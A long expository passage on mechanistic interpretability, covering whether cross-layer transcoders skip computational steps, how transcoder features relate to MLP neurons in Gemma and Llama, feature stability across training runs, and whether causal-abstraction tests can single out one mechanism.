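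The usual penalty also favors CLT features that write to many layers, because it depends on the length of all a feature's write directions joined into one vector. That length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. If a feature writes to 16 layers with a direction of length 1 at each, the joined length is √16 = 4. Sixteen separate features that each write to one layer with a direction of length 1 would have a total length of 16. Adding a seventeenth layer to the first feature increases its joined length by only √17 − √16, or about 0.12.

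The tanh function widens the gap. If every activation is 1 and the constant c is 1, the penalty is tanh(4), or almost exactly 1, for the single feature and 16 × tanh(1), or about 12.2, for the sixteen separate features. Lange and colleagues point out that extra write directions add no penalty in CLTs that use a TopK rule, which fixes the number of active features instead of penalizing them.

The discount is useful because it encourages a CLT to merge repetitive chains like the seven Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues add that merging makes a single missing feature less likely to prevent researchers from tracing the output back to the prompt. But the CLT gets the same discount whether later layers repeat information or use it to calculate something new.

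Lange and colleagues suggest two ways to tell these cases apart. The first is to compare the directions in which the two layers write. If they are roughly perpendicular, the later layer probably isn't just strengthening the earlier result. The second is to block the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should survive if both layers only add to the same information, and break down if the later layer depends on the earlier result.

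### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

A Boolean function with only 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to memorise. A function of 20 binary inputs would have more than a million combinations, and a transcoder might have to learn the steps. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for the same bias in real language networks.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while activity in the single-layer transcoders was similar from layer to layer. They trained all the single-layer transcoders together, with one shared loss, to check that the imbalance didn't simply come from differences between GPT-2's layers.

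They also traced which features supported Gemma-2-2B's top answer on several dozen prompts. With single-layer transcoders, features in all layers contributed about equally. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the support came from features in layers 0 and 1.

We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps. But a CLT that worked as intended would also favour early layers, because it would represent a persistent property once, in the layer where the property first appears. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature which legitimately persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between. The GPT-2 and Gemma measurements can't show how much of the imbalance comes from shortcuts and how much from persistent features.

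Their most detailed case study concerns the MIT licence, a short legal text included with much free software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma continues with "sell". The two kinds of transcoder imply different mechanisms for this continuation.

With single-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" while another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The verb features get their input from the earlier verbs in the list and from features for legal and software text. On this account, Gemma recites the licence using ordinary grammar and a small memorised correction. In the CLT's graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. This would mean that Gemma looks up the next word from the words before it, without using general grammar.

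Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb features, so they tested whether these features did anything in other text. They had a language model write 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that didn't. The verb features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Suppressing the features on the licence made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence with a similar list, suppressing them shifted the predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

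This is fairly good evidence that Gemma responds to the direction that these features write. If Gemma had no general machinery for verb forms, it would seem a strange coincidence that one direction controls the verb form in both a real and an invented licence. But the features did not activate on nine of the 20 lists, so "present-tense verbs" is probably too broad a label. The experiment also started from directions taken from the single-layer transcoders, and Gemma might respond to such a direction without normally using it to recite the licence.

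Lange and colleagues allow that Gemma may use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be correct and the single-layer transcoders would show an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. Olah's experiment gives another reason for caution. A widely copied licence is the kind of repeated input that leads transcoders to memorise, but Gemma itself may well have memorised it.

In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested that this CLT had simply missed a feature. Lange replied that missing features in the middle layers was the problem, since the sparsity loss encourages it, and that he and his co-authors were working on more cases. He also said they couldn't explain why CLTs fail on memorised sequences. If CLTs tend to turn everything into lookup, those sequences should be the easiest for them.

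### How far the mechanisms can diverge

Olah argues that the divergence is limited because each transcoder predicts the network's real internal state after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for an elaborate alternative. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching every layer and training on varied text will reduce the problem. They also warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a very different function from the network's and make large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

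The CLT for the Boolean network met both of their conditions, in a small way. It matched every layer on every possible input and still skipped a step. A sorting program could do something similar if it started by writing down both its next memory state and the one after that. Its memory could match insertion sort's at every stage, but the later state would not depend on the earlier one. A single-layer transcoder can't do this because it has to calculate each layer's output from that layer's input. Olah's argument is therefore stronger for single-layer transcoders, although his own example shows that they can still get the mechanism within a layer wrong.

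Some readers of Lange and colleagues' work care about an unfaithful mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. They wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that a faithful surrogate should behave like the network on new data, but thinks faithfulness requires more. One network could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would get the right answer for any two numbers, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

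The Boolean network shows how weak a test on new inputs can be. The four idealised lookup features, one for each true combination, give exactly the same value of i as the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. Outside that range they can go wrong. With a = 0, b = 0, c = −1 and d = 2, the network gives h = 2 and i = 1, while the lookup features give i = 0. The trained CLT has different weights and might fail sooner. Testing the idealised features on thousands of fractional inputs between −1 and 1 would show no error in i, but forcing h to 0 reveals on the first input that they skip a step. The skipped step therefore matters even to readers who care only about predictions, if they want to predict what happens when someone alters the network.

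### Proposed fixes

Most of the remedies that Lange and colleagues list are ideas that they hadn't yet tried.

| Change to the training | Intended effect | Drawback | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the MLP's Jacobian | Penalises outputs that change in the wrong way | Transcoders may cheat, and a perfect match isn't desirable | Removed the datapoint feature in the absolute-value network |
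| Penalise the write direction at each layer separately | Makes 16 equal write directions cost 16 instead of 4 | Leaves some incentive to merge steps | An informal trial on Qwen-3 networks found little change in how activity was spread over the layers |
| Penalise uneven activity across layers | Stops early layers from taking over | May force features into layers that do little | None reported |
| Let features write only to the next few layers | Prevents long skips | Short skips remain possible, and long chains need several features | None reported |
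| Reward features that track neurons | Ties features to the network's internal states | Assumes that neurons are good units | A related method cost little reconstruction accuracy |

Lange and colleagues consider the separate penalty the most promising experiment for the near term, because it directly removes the discount on write directions. It might not be enough even in their own network. On the worked input, with activations of 1 and ignoring tanh, features for e, h and i would have a total penalty of 3. A single lookup feature that writes all three values has a penalty of √3, or about 1.7, under the usual method. Under the separate penalty, its writes would add √2 at layer 0 and 1 at layer 1, for a total of about 2.4. This is still less than 3, because the lookup feature also merges e and h within layer 0.

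Limiting how far a feature can write greatly reduces the compute needed to train a CLT. In a network with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of write directions, one for each pair of a reading layer and a layer it can write to. If each feature could write to only five layers, the CLT would need about 400. But the limit would not have helped in the Boolean network, where the CLT skipped only one layer.

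Jacobian matching would penalise that skip. On the worked input, i rises at a rate of 1 with each of e, f, g and h, but the CLT has no active features at layer 1, so all four of its rates are 0. The penalty on this input would be 4, even though the CLT's outputs are exactly right. Olah tried the method only on a network with a single MLP, which had no later layer to skip.

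## Which transcoder features correspond to parts of the network

Researchers knew the true parts of the absolute-value network and the Boolean network because they had chosen the weights. Nobody has a list of the true parts of a trained language network. Researchers can still test clause (a) of the 3M requirement, which requires a model's variables to stand for components, by comparing each transcoder feature with the MLP's neurons. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski did this for 13 openly available transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that some features were close copies of single neurons. The evidence that the other features correspond to anything in the network is much weaker.

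### Features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a high cosine similarity with those of a single neuron. They use thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, which are far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

A neuron's read direction takes some work to define here, because these networks have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. If the readings are g and u, a strongly active neuron has an activation of about

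g × u = (g + u)²/4 − (g − u)²/4.

When g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, so the neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two directions. If g stays at 3 and u is −2, the activation is −6, and the neuron responds mainly to the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

In the second half of the layers, 4% to 31% of a transcoder's features were neuron features at the 0.7 threshold. But these features were active more than ten times as often as the others, so they made up 14% to 59% of the active features, and over half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Their share of the active features was usually smaller in the first half of the layers.

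Neuron features match their neurons in activation as well as direction. Given one token where a typical neuron feature is active and one where it isn't, the neuron is more active on the first about 98% of the time. But the match is partial. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the layer examined most closely, a neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, representing the neuron's strong responses but not its weaker ones.

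Attribution graphs contain many neuron features too, but mostly near the output. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, the network in the Dallas example, neuron features made up about 11% of the nodes in the first third of the layers and 45% in the last third. So a late feature that promotes "Austin" is more likely to correspond to a single neuron than an early feature that responds to "Dallas".

### Whether the features respond to changes as the MLP does

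A feature can have a similar direction to a neuron and still compute something different, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, the tables of how fast each output changes with each input. Olah had used Jacobians as a training target. A transcoder's Jacobian on a given token is a sum with one term for each active feature, so they could calculate the part that comes from neuron features alone. Their measure, Jacobian alignment, is the cosine similarity between two Jacobians, each treated as one long list of numbers.

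In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder released by Google DeepMind had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. Nearly all of this alignment came from its neuron features, which scored about 0.3 on their own, while all its other features together scored about 0.05.

A feature that stands for a group of neurons can score as well on this test as one that copies a single neuron, even though the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose twelve neurons are active, equally strongly and in perpendicular directions. A feature that copies one of them has an alignment of 1/√12, or about 0.29, with the MLP. A feature that reads and writes the sum of all twelve has the same alignment. If the other features were clean summaries of active groups, they should have scored better than 0.05.

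At an alignment of 0.3, the transcoder's table would account for only about 9% of the MLP's table, measured by squared size, even after the best possible rescaling. Keeping the same number of the most active neurons and discarding the rest gave alignments 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers.

### Removing the features that do addition

A Jacobian describes the response to very small changes, but researchers often want to know what happens when they remove something entirely. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested removal on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, which write into a small set of directions. Silencing those neurons cut the network's accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%.

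Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write into the same directions. Subtracting these features' contributions from the real MLP's output reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as silencing the neurons did. This is good evidence that the features together capture the part of the layer that matters for addition.

This experiment is weaker evidence about which of the 87 features are real parts of the network. Only 63 of them closely matched a neuron, and removing those 63 left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that they are artefacts of incomplete training. But if the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should also have left accuracy near 75%, and accuracy fell further. The 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone, perhaps because the two groups write overlapping information and the network can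 still add when that signal is reduced, but not when almost none of it is left.

### Training the transcoder again

If features are parts of the network, one might expect every training run to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one comparison, on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such features are a useful way to divide up a network's internal values, rather than a list of the features the network "truly" uses.

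Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the second run had a feature whose read and write directions both matched its own at 0.7 or better.

| Type of transcoder | Total features | Recurring features | Neuron features | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
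| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | About 20% at most |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred in the TopK transcoders, which activate a fixed number of features per token. Making a transcoder 30 times wider only about doubled the number of recurring features. According to the abstract of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

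The JumpReLU transcoder in the last row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion. At least 54,000 of its features recurred without matching any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain them. This exception matters because most of the 13 open transcoders are JumpReLU transcoders, as are the cross-layer transcoders used to make Ameisen and colleagues' graphs.

Some features may fail to recur because training barely changes them. In a wide TopK transcoder, features that matched a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

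A feature that keeps much of its random start can fail the seed test even if training moves it towards a meaningful direction. Suppose training moves one feature in each of two runs towards the same direction, but each keeps a cosine similarity of c with its own start. The two features then have a cosine similarity of about 1 − c². They count as a match if c is 0.48, which gives 0.77, but not if c is 0.6, which gives 0.64.

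The starting directions also affect how many neuron features researchers find. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each read direction at a neuron's direction instead of a random one, the share of features whose read direction ended up fairly close to a neuron's (similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Training on the MLP's outputs therefore doesn't determine whether features should look like neurons. Neuron features are better evidence about the network when they emerge from a random start, because the starting directions didn't already contain them.

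A feature can be easy to understand even if it wasn't learned in training. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Real features that don't recur

A feature that does not recur across training runs may still be real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. About 52% of one autoencoder's features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

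Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features, to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features from different runs still occupied much the same region of the network's internal space, but they pointed in different directions within it.

To test whether real features can fail to reappear across training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. They placed 20 of the directions in a single plane and spread the other 80 across the whole space. Autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 were also real, but two axes are enough to describe a plane, and many choices of directions in it describe the data nearly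 as well.

The instability also depends on the training method. On the same layer of GPT-2, about 10% of features were unstable with the TopK rule but only 0.3% with an older method that penalises activity, at similar sparsity. The older method reconstructed the layer less accurately. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from its parts.

Recurrence has the opposite weakness. It did distinguish a trained network from a random one, since stable features nearly vanished when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. But all their runs saw the same data in the same order, so features could recur because of the data or the training objective. The datapoint feature in Olah's experiment would probably appear in every run, because every run would include the repeated input and the sparsity penalty that produce it. Stability is therefore a useful first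 filter, but a researcher still needs an intervention to show that a stable feature corresponds to something in the network. The autoencoders in these runs describe values at one point in GPT-2, so the exact percentages may not carry over to transcoders.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse predictions

The usual score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 when reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than always giving the average output. FVU weights errors of the same size equally in every direction, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

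Suppose an MLP writes (10, 1), and later layers use only the second number, which is how much "Austin" outscores "Houston". If those are the only two candidates, the network gives "Austin" a probability of 73%. A surrogate that writes (9.9, 0) has a squared error of 1.01 and gives "Austin" 50%. Another that writes (7, 1) has a larger squared error, 9, but gives "Austin" 73%, the same as the network. KL divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities, is 0.11 for the first surrogate and 0 for the second.

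Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP with its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This replacement beat the transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures, and in Gemma 3 4B their FVU was above 1. Adding more terms to the correction lowered the FVU further but not the KL divergence.

Those extra terms support the view that a surrogate can gain accuracy in ways that don't matter to the network's behaviour. But only the neurons had a correction trained partly on KL divergence, and the test would be fairer if the transcoders had one too.

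### Recovering units known in advance

No one can check these methods against Gemma's true features, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language network whose units are easier to identify. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token can write to the residual stream, which pushes each neuron to specialise. For example, one neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moment when a character learns a lesson.

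A transcoder and a sparse autoencoder were trained on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. Each neuron was matched to the learned feature with the most similar write direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher when the number of active features or the rule for choosing them was changed.

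This is surprising because the autoencoder's task is easier. It reconstructs the MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoder has to predict the output from the input. Korznikov and colleagues think the harder task helps because many sets of directions can describe the outputs well, but fewer can also be used to predict the outputs from the inputs.

The transcoder had limited success in matching the layer's units. It reproduced the MLP's output with an error of only about 1%, but its average match on read directions was 0.564, so a typical unit would fail the 0.7 standard for neuron features. The conditions were also favourable, since the layer really was a sparse sum of units and the transcoder had exactly as many features as there were units. Nobody knows the right number of features for an ordinary network.

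Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result without sparsity. They trained an MLP with the same design and number of neurons as one in Gemma 3 4B to copy it. The copy left about 2% of the variance unexplained but had close matches for only 73% of the original neurons. A copy with a quarter as many neurons matched about 6%. A transcoder's failure to find a unit is therefore only weak evidence that the unit isn't there.

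### Whether neurons are the right standard

Counting neuron features assumes that neurons are the components a feature has to match. This is reasonable because an MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Mixing the neurons' inputs while keeping the nonlinearity the same would change the function the layer computes, so neurons are natural units for explaining what happens inside the MLP.

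Individual neurons may not be the right units for explaining what the layer contributes to the rest of the network. If a feature corresponds to a fixed group of four equally important, perpendicular neurons, its cosine similarity with each is 0.5, so it fails the test for matching a single neuron even if the group always acts together. At a threshold of 0.7, an equal mixture of two neurons just passes and an equal mixture of three fails. Shi and colleagues add that neurons can respond to several features merely because the features' directions are rotated away from the neurons' directions, even when the network has enough dimensions to keep every feature separate.

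Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed many sparse units, with about 150 of them accounting for 80% of its activity. One neuron combined a unit that promotes names of body parts after "own" with a unit that promotes verbs after "they". Even a transcoder that recovered the sparse units this dense layer learned to imitate would have few features that correspond to single neurons.

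The training history alone doesn't show that those sparse units are components of the dense network, because a network can imitate a system without containing that system's parts. They would be components if each unit were carried by an identifiable group of dense neurons, and if changing that group had the effect that the unit predicts. Each sparse unit did leave a fairly compact trace, with 80% of its activity in about 20 dense neurons.

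Transcoders for ordinary networks also have features for concepts that no single neuron represents cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with 0% for single neurons. The advantage depended heavily on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 22% for one type of transcoder and under 3% for another.

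They also gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate. In layer 22, the model activated one neuron that responds to both "red" and "transparent", one that responds to colours, and one that responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The write direction of one of these features was close to a mixture of four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

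This "red" feature is plausibly a group of neurons that satisfies clause (a). Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary and are unsure how far the network itself represents such features. A direct test would set the four neurons to the activity the feature implies and check whether the later layers respond as they do to the feature.

Cross-layer transcoders are harder to assess, partly because only two of the 13 transcoders were of this type. In both, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less like any neuron at the layer they read. This could happen if the features skipped steps, which is the concern, but also if they legitimately merged a neuron with others in later layers. The Jacobian tests can't distinguish these explanations because they compared one layer at a time and only for tiny changes.

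## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Several different accounts of a network's mechanism could pass every test that researchers run. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine it uniquely, and the same question arises about mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a lack of identifiability from estimation error, in which results vary with the random seed or the choice of data. More data reduces estimation error, but more of the same data won't single out one explanation if incompatible ones fit all of it equally well.

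### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions such as XOR and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In their terms, an explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping that locates the algorithm's variables in the network. Researchers usually look for the two in one of these orders:

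- **Where-then-what:** find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret what its neurons compute.
- **What-then-where:** start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that could carry its variables.

A circuit is valid if its outputs match the network's, that is, if its circuit error is zero. An interpretation of the circuit must also be consistent, meaning that translating the neurons' activations into the algorithm's values and then finishing the algorithm gives the same result as letting the network finish and then translating. For the what-then-where order, the test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Researchers copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, make the matching swap in the algorithm, and count how often the network and the algorithm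 then give the same answer.

A made-up network with four neurons shows how several explanations can pass. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and computes

p = ReLU(x − y), q = ReLU(y − x), r = ReLU(x + y), s = ReLU(x + y − 1).

The network outputs "true" if p + q + r − 2s is above 0.5, which happens when exactly one input is 1. Deleting r and s leaves every answer correct, and the remaining circuit detects one input without the other. The answers also stay correct if p and q are deleted instead, but then the circuit computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are. Six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons make no errors. A single neuron can also have more than one interpretation. In the whole network, r takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and a researcher could count it as true from 1 upwards (an OR) or only at 2 (an AND). Both readings are consistent with the network's answers,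 because p and q already determine them.

In one network that computes XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, they found 159 mappings that passed their tests. Bigger networks had many more explanations.

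Some of this excess comes from a weak criterion. A circuit with no errors shows what part of the network can do with the rest deleted, which isn't necessarily what that part does in the whole network. Interchange interventions leave the rest of the network in place, but they didn't produce a unique answer either.

The same problem seems to occur in language networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text but kept the task the same in Pythia networks with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found circuits with different parts that could replace one another. One could reasonably call these circuits versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable, which makes them competing explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset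 of the neuron groups that such demonstrations report, in networks from three families. Alternatives were common when the network's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. These results concern circuits made of the network's own components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits made of learned features, like those in attribution graphs, have as many alternatives.

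### When an algorithm and a network agree

Interchange interventions belong to a general theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present it as an account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. The theory needs a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and another from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed change,

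translation of (the changed network's result) = (the result of the algorithm with the matching change).

One of their examples is a network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and reports whether the answer to "does a equal b?" matches the answer to "does c equal d?" Its first layer has neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), whose activations are equal only when a equals b, so the pair corresponds to the algorithm's variable "a equals b". For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the two answers differ. If a researcher replaces the pair's activations with those from a run in which a and b are both 0, the algorithm's variable becomes true, the two answers match, and the network should change its output accordingly. The network also has a middle layer that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, which the theory allows because an abstraction leaves out some details.

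Agreement under matched changes is close to clause (b) of Kaplan and Craver's requirement, which concerns causal relations. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, comes closer to clause (a) because it assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons.

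Without such a restriction, a change of variables can turn one algorithm into another. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system for the same task. It stores whether a equals b, separately computes and stores the final answer from all four inputs, and then copies that answer to the output. Neither stored value stands for "c equals d", but that comparison is true exactly when the two stored values are the same, so someone could define it as a new variable and use it in place of the stored answer. Described this way, the system makes two comparisons and then combines them.

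Which description is right depends on what counts as a single change. If an experimenter overwrites only the stored value for "a equals b", the output stays the same, because the system copies the other value. The new description requires changing "a equals b" while leaving "c equals d" alone, and to do that she has to overwrite both stored values whenever the answer should change.

Philosophers of mind have faced a similar difficulty. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost any object can count as running almost any program. These "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that a mapping must meet stricter conditions. David Chalmers, for example, required the system to divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

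### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of the triviality argument for neural networks. To find an algorithm's variables in a network, researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to each variable, swap them between inputs, and convert the result back into activations. They train the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's answers after the same swap. Most use linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

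Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. Their proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each input produces a distinct state at every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has room to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Because each input produces a distinct state, a complex enough map can recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performed.

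Sutter and colleagues showed this problem in practice with a small network they trained on a version of the two-comparisons task. With linear maps, the algorithm was much harder to align with the third layer than with earlier ones, which taken alone would seem to show where the network keeps the comparisons. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for an untrained network with random weights.

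They also tested Pythia language networks on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. Only the two larger networks, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet before training, when the weights were random, a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with every network at 100% IIA. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

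The maps had low IIA when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had found a real mechanism for tracking the recipient should have worked on new names too, so success on very different inputs is better evidence than a high score on similar ones. Linear maps also followed the 410-million-weight network's progress more closely, and reached near-perfect alignment only once it was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps.

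### Restricting the map

In 2021, Cao and Yamins proposed a revised requirement, 3M++, for neural networks that serve as models of the brain. It adds two conditions to the original. The model must be runnable, taking the same kind of input as the real system, including new examples, and producing the behaviour. The mapping between the model and the brain must also be the same kind that researchers need to map one animal's brain onto another's.

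No two monkeys have matching neurons throughout the visual system. In its higher areas, researchers often predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in the corresponding area of another. For their mapping condition, Cao and Yamins argue that a model should meet the same standard, so each real neuron should be a weighted sum of the model's units in the corresponding layer. This excludes a single enormous layer of units that imitates the whole visual system, because relating it to a series of brain areas would take a different kind of mapping. It also excludes a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to reproduce a single nerve cell's responses. That network predicts the cell's output well, but its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell.

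The condition answers the triviality problem because the limit on the mapping comes from comparing brains, not from the hypothesis under test. If weighted sums are enough to relate two animals' brains, a researcher can't use a deep non-linear map just because her preferred algorithm needs one.

Allowing only linear maps may lead a researcher to reject a true account, though, because a linear map may miss information that the system stores in a non-linear form. Cao and Yamins present the choice of linear maps as provisional, since nobody had recorded enough neurons from different animals to know which kind of map relates one animal's neurons to another's. They also note that linear maps are too permissive in one way, because a weighted sum can change what fraction of the units respond to faces, and that fraction seems to be a real feature of the brain.

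*Parasite Features* (2026) showed that linear maps also sometimes link causally unrelated parts of a network in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps were more prone to this error.

Applying 3M++ to an artificial network requires deciding what population the network belongs to, a question that doesn't arise for monkeys. The population could be all the networks that would result from training the same design from different random starting weights. But someone who wants to explain one particular copy of Gemma has no variation between individuals to allow for. The strictest mapping would then match single neurons, much as Shabalin and Piotrowski did when they looked for transcoder features that copy a neuron.

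### What limits a transcoder

A transcoder's encoder, which computes its features, is also a learned map from activations to new variables. It is more constrained than the maps Sutter and colleagues used. Each feature is a weighted sum followed by a cut-off, whereas their most complex map for a language network had eight layers. More importantly, an alignment map is trained to make the chosen algorithm fit, but a transcoder is not trained to confirm a researcher's hypothesis about Texas.

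However, a transcoder's size makes it more flexible. When Cao and Yamins exclude enormous shallow networks, they point out that one layer with enough units can approximate almost any function. With millions of features, a transcoder can reserve some for narrow combinations of inputs, as the CLT for the Boolean network did at layer 0. Whether 3M++ would exclude that CLT depends on what researchers compare. The CLT had no active features at layer 1, so a weighted sum of its features there could not reproduce the network's neuron. But it estimated the layer 1 output perfectly, so it would pass a comparison of outputs alone.

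People add another map when they label features and group them under names such as "say a sport". They often expect a particular mechanism, and they can group the features however they like unless they adopt a rule beforehand, as Hanna and Ameisen did for planning features.

Of the models that researchers build from a transcoder, the replacement model meets the runnable condition because it runs on new prompts. The local replacement model, which is used to produce attribution graphs, fails the condition because its corrections fit only one prompt.

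### What to do with surviving rivals

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses to their counts. Pragmatic researchers can give up on uniqueness and accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Researchers who think understanding requires a single explanation can look for stricter criteria.

The pragmatic response works only if the purpose is clear. In the made-up XOR network, an account that mentions only p and q predicts every answer, and so does one that mentions only r and s. Someone who wants to predict answers can use either. But either would mislead someone who wants to break the network's ability to compute XOR, because silencing one pair leaves the other to give the right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly notes that explanations that fitted the old data equally well can disagree without limit on new data.

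The stricter response treats each surviving account as a how-possibly explanation, one that describes how the network might work, until further evidence separates it from its rivals. Researchers can still assert whatever the surviving accounts have in common. In the XOR network, the two accounts are rivals only until researchers silence each pair in turn, which would show that the pairs work in parallel and that neither account is the whole mechanism.

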